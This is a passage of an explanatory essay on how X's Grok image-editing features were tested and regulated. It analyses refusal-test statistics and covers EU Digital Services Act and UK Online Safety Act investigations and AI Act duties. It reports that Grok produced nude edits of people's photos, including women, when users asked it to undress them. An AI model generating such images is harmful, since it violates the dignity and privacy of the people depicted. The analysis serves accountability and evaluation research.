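The bot made 42 nude pictures in 6,000 tests, or 0.7%, which is where the company got "fewer than 1%". But two thirds of the tests were outright requests for nudity, and nobody knows what share of real requests will be of each kind. The rate in use depends mostly on how many people ask to change a stranger's clothing:

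```
2% of all requests:     0.02 × 8%  =  0.16%
20% of all requests:    0.20 × 8%  =  1.6%
```

At a million requests a day, that is the difference between 1,600 and 16,000 nude pictures. The company's forecast holds only if these requests stay below about one in eight. The company can't tell from its sample of ordinary edits whether they will, because people in a private photo app don't reply to strangers.

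The 8% is uncertain, because ten requests about the same photograph are not independent. If the correlation between results for the same photograph is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 500 tests give about as much information as 135 independent ones. The margin of error is then nearly 5 percentage points either way. The company also counted only nudity, so it could miss much of the kind of abuse that Fontana and colleagues found on X.

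The claim that the bot is safe is the weakest, because the company never defined "safe". The comparison between versions is better supported. Suppose the old version made 100 nude pictures in the same 500 clothing tests, a rate of 20%. The difference of 12 points is larger than its margin of error, which is about 8 points even after allowing for the correlated results. A reader can therefore accept the narrower conclusion that the new version produced nudity less often than the old one when staff asked the bot to change a stranger's clothing in threads like these.

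That doesn't mean fewer people will be harmed. If the public launch multiplies such requests by more than 2.5, the new version will produce more nude pictures than the old one. The company could make its report more useful by forecasting the rate for each kind of request and publishing the actual rates a month after launch.

### What the EU requires of X

European law already requires large platforms to assess some changes before launching them. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to "very large online platforms", including X. They must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that come from the design or functioning of their service "and its related systems", or from how people use it. They must do this at least once a year, and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment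 must be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

A refusal score could be part of such an assessment, but the law also requires companies to assess use, which an isolated test leaves out. Article 34 doesn't prescribe a method or a sample size. It is also circular, because a company has to judge whether a function is likely to have a critical impact before it knows whether it must assess that function in advance. A company that expects little harm may therefore never do the assessment that would show it was wrong.

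On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had met these duties when it added Grok. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission is examining whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that on the same day, the Commission widened an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

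X's published assessments don't help its case because they leave out Grok. Vergnolle, who is preparing a study of the three annual reports, found that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged its controls adequate. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

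The case was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission had not published preliminary findings about Grok. The Commission can inspect the company or order interim measures while the case continues, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. It had already fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, partly over researchers' access to X's data. Outsiders need such access to check a company's forecast against a sample of what it publishes.

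Two other cases give some idea of what the Commission considers an inadequate assessment. In November 2026, it made a preliminary finding against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which the app keeps recommending similar videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the harm comes from repeated recommendations. An assessor who judged one video at a time could easily miss it.

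The other case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission criticises Meta for not sufficiently assessing tactics that scammers had used repeatedly. If the Commission holds X to the same standard, X will find it hard to call the events of December 2025 unforeseeable, because journalists had reported in May that users were asking Grok to undress women. Both findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

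### What the UK requires of X

Britain's Online Safety Act sets a lower threshold for a new assessment. Section 9 requires one before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", whether or not the company thinks the impact is likely to be critical. The company may still dispute whether a change is significant.

The Act also specifies that the assessment must consider who uses the service, the different ways they use it, and which functions make illegal content easier to produce or spread. The assessment must cover how easily, quickly and widely such content can travel, and how severely it might harm individuals. An in-place evaluation of Grok has to measure much the same things, although the Act leaves the sampling method to the company.

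Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, tried to prevent people from seeing illegal intimate images, and removed such images quickly. The duty to assess illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, nine days after X users could first tag Grok in replies, so the image-editing features of December 2025 are a clearer test of the duty than the original launch.

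Ofcom has done some in-place testing itself. In February and March 2026, its researchers studied X and Grok on X using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, describes this work as a behavioural audit. The audit could show what X allowed at that time, but not what X would have found by testing the editing features before their launch, because X had changed its safeguards in January. X also limited tagging to paying users midway through the audit. For a separate project on content harmful to children, Ofcom planned to test generative AI systems through their programming interfaces, which is closer to an isolated evaluation.

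On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties without reaching a finding on them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom has reached the stage of deciding whether X met its duties. But according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

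In early December, the case was still open and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out any breaches it believes it has found. X could then respond before Ofcom made a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Duties on the developer and duties on the platform

The Digital Services Act and the relevant parts of the Online Safety Act apply to X as a platform. The EU's AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet those duties. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter, as xAI has, agree to make their evaluations externally valid, which means the results should be calibrated well enough to represent the model's behaviour outside the test environment.

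In principle, that would rule out using a refusal score from a private chat to describe how a model behaves through a public account without further evidence. But the code concentrates on large-scale dangers. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could test all four well and learn little about edited photographs. The EU also banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best answer when the EU has yet to enforce its existing ones vigorously.

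In Britain, the division between the two roles has limited what Ofcom can do. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act covers AI-generated material that users share with one another or find through a search, but generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one person. Services with pornographic material may have to check users' ages. Two weeks later, City AM reported that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted to extend the Act to AI chatbots. The UK's data protection regulator has wider scope in this case and is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they built in adequate safeguards against the use of people's personal data to make harmful images.

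A company that owns both the model and the platform still has separate duties for each. Ofcom is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, the legal provider of X in the UK, regardless of who owns the model. In the EU, the preamble to the AI Act is meant to avoid duplication. If a model is built into a very large platform, regulators should presume that the platform's risk assessment also satisfies the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Regulators have little reason to presume this if the platform left its own chatbot out of the assessment.

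When a platform licenses a model from another firm, the platform may see only the model card, and the developer may never see the threads in which people use the model. X and xAI don't have this practical excuse for not testing the whole system before launch, because they are under common ownership and can combine their records.

The legal position can still depend on where a picture appears. Someone in Britain who uses the standalone Grok app to undress a colleague in a photograph breaks the law even if they keep the result private, because requesting such a picture became an offence on 6 February 2026. Under the position Ofcom described that month, it could not pursue xAI for creating the picture. If Grok posts the same picture under the colleague's photograph on X, Ofcom can ask whether X assessed that risk and how quickly it took the picture down.
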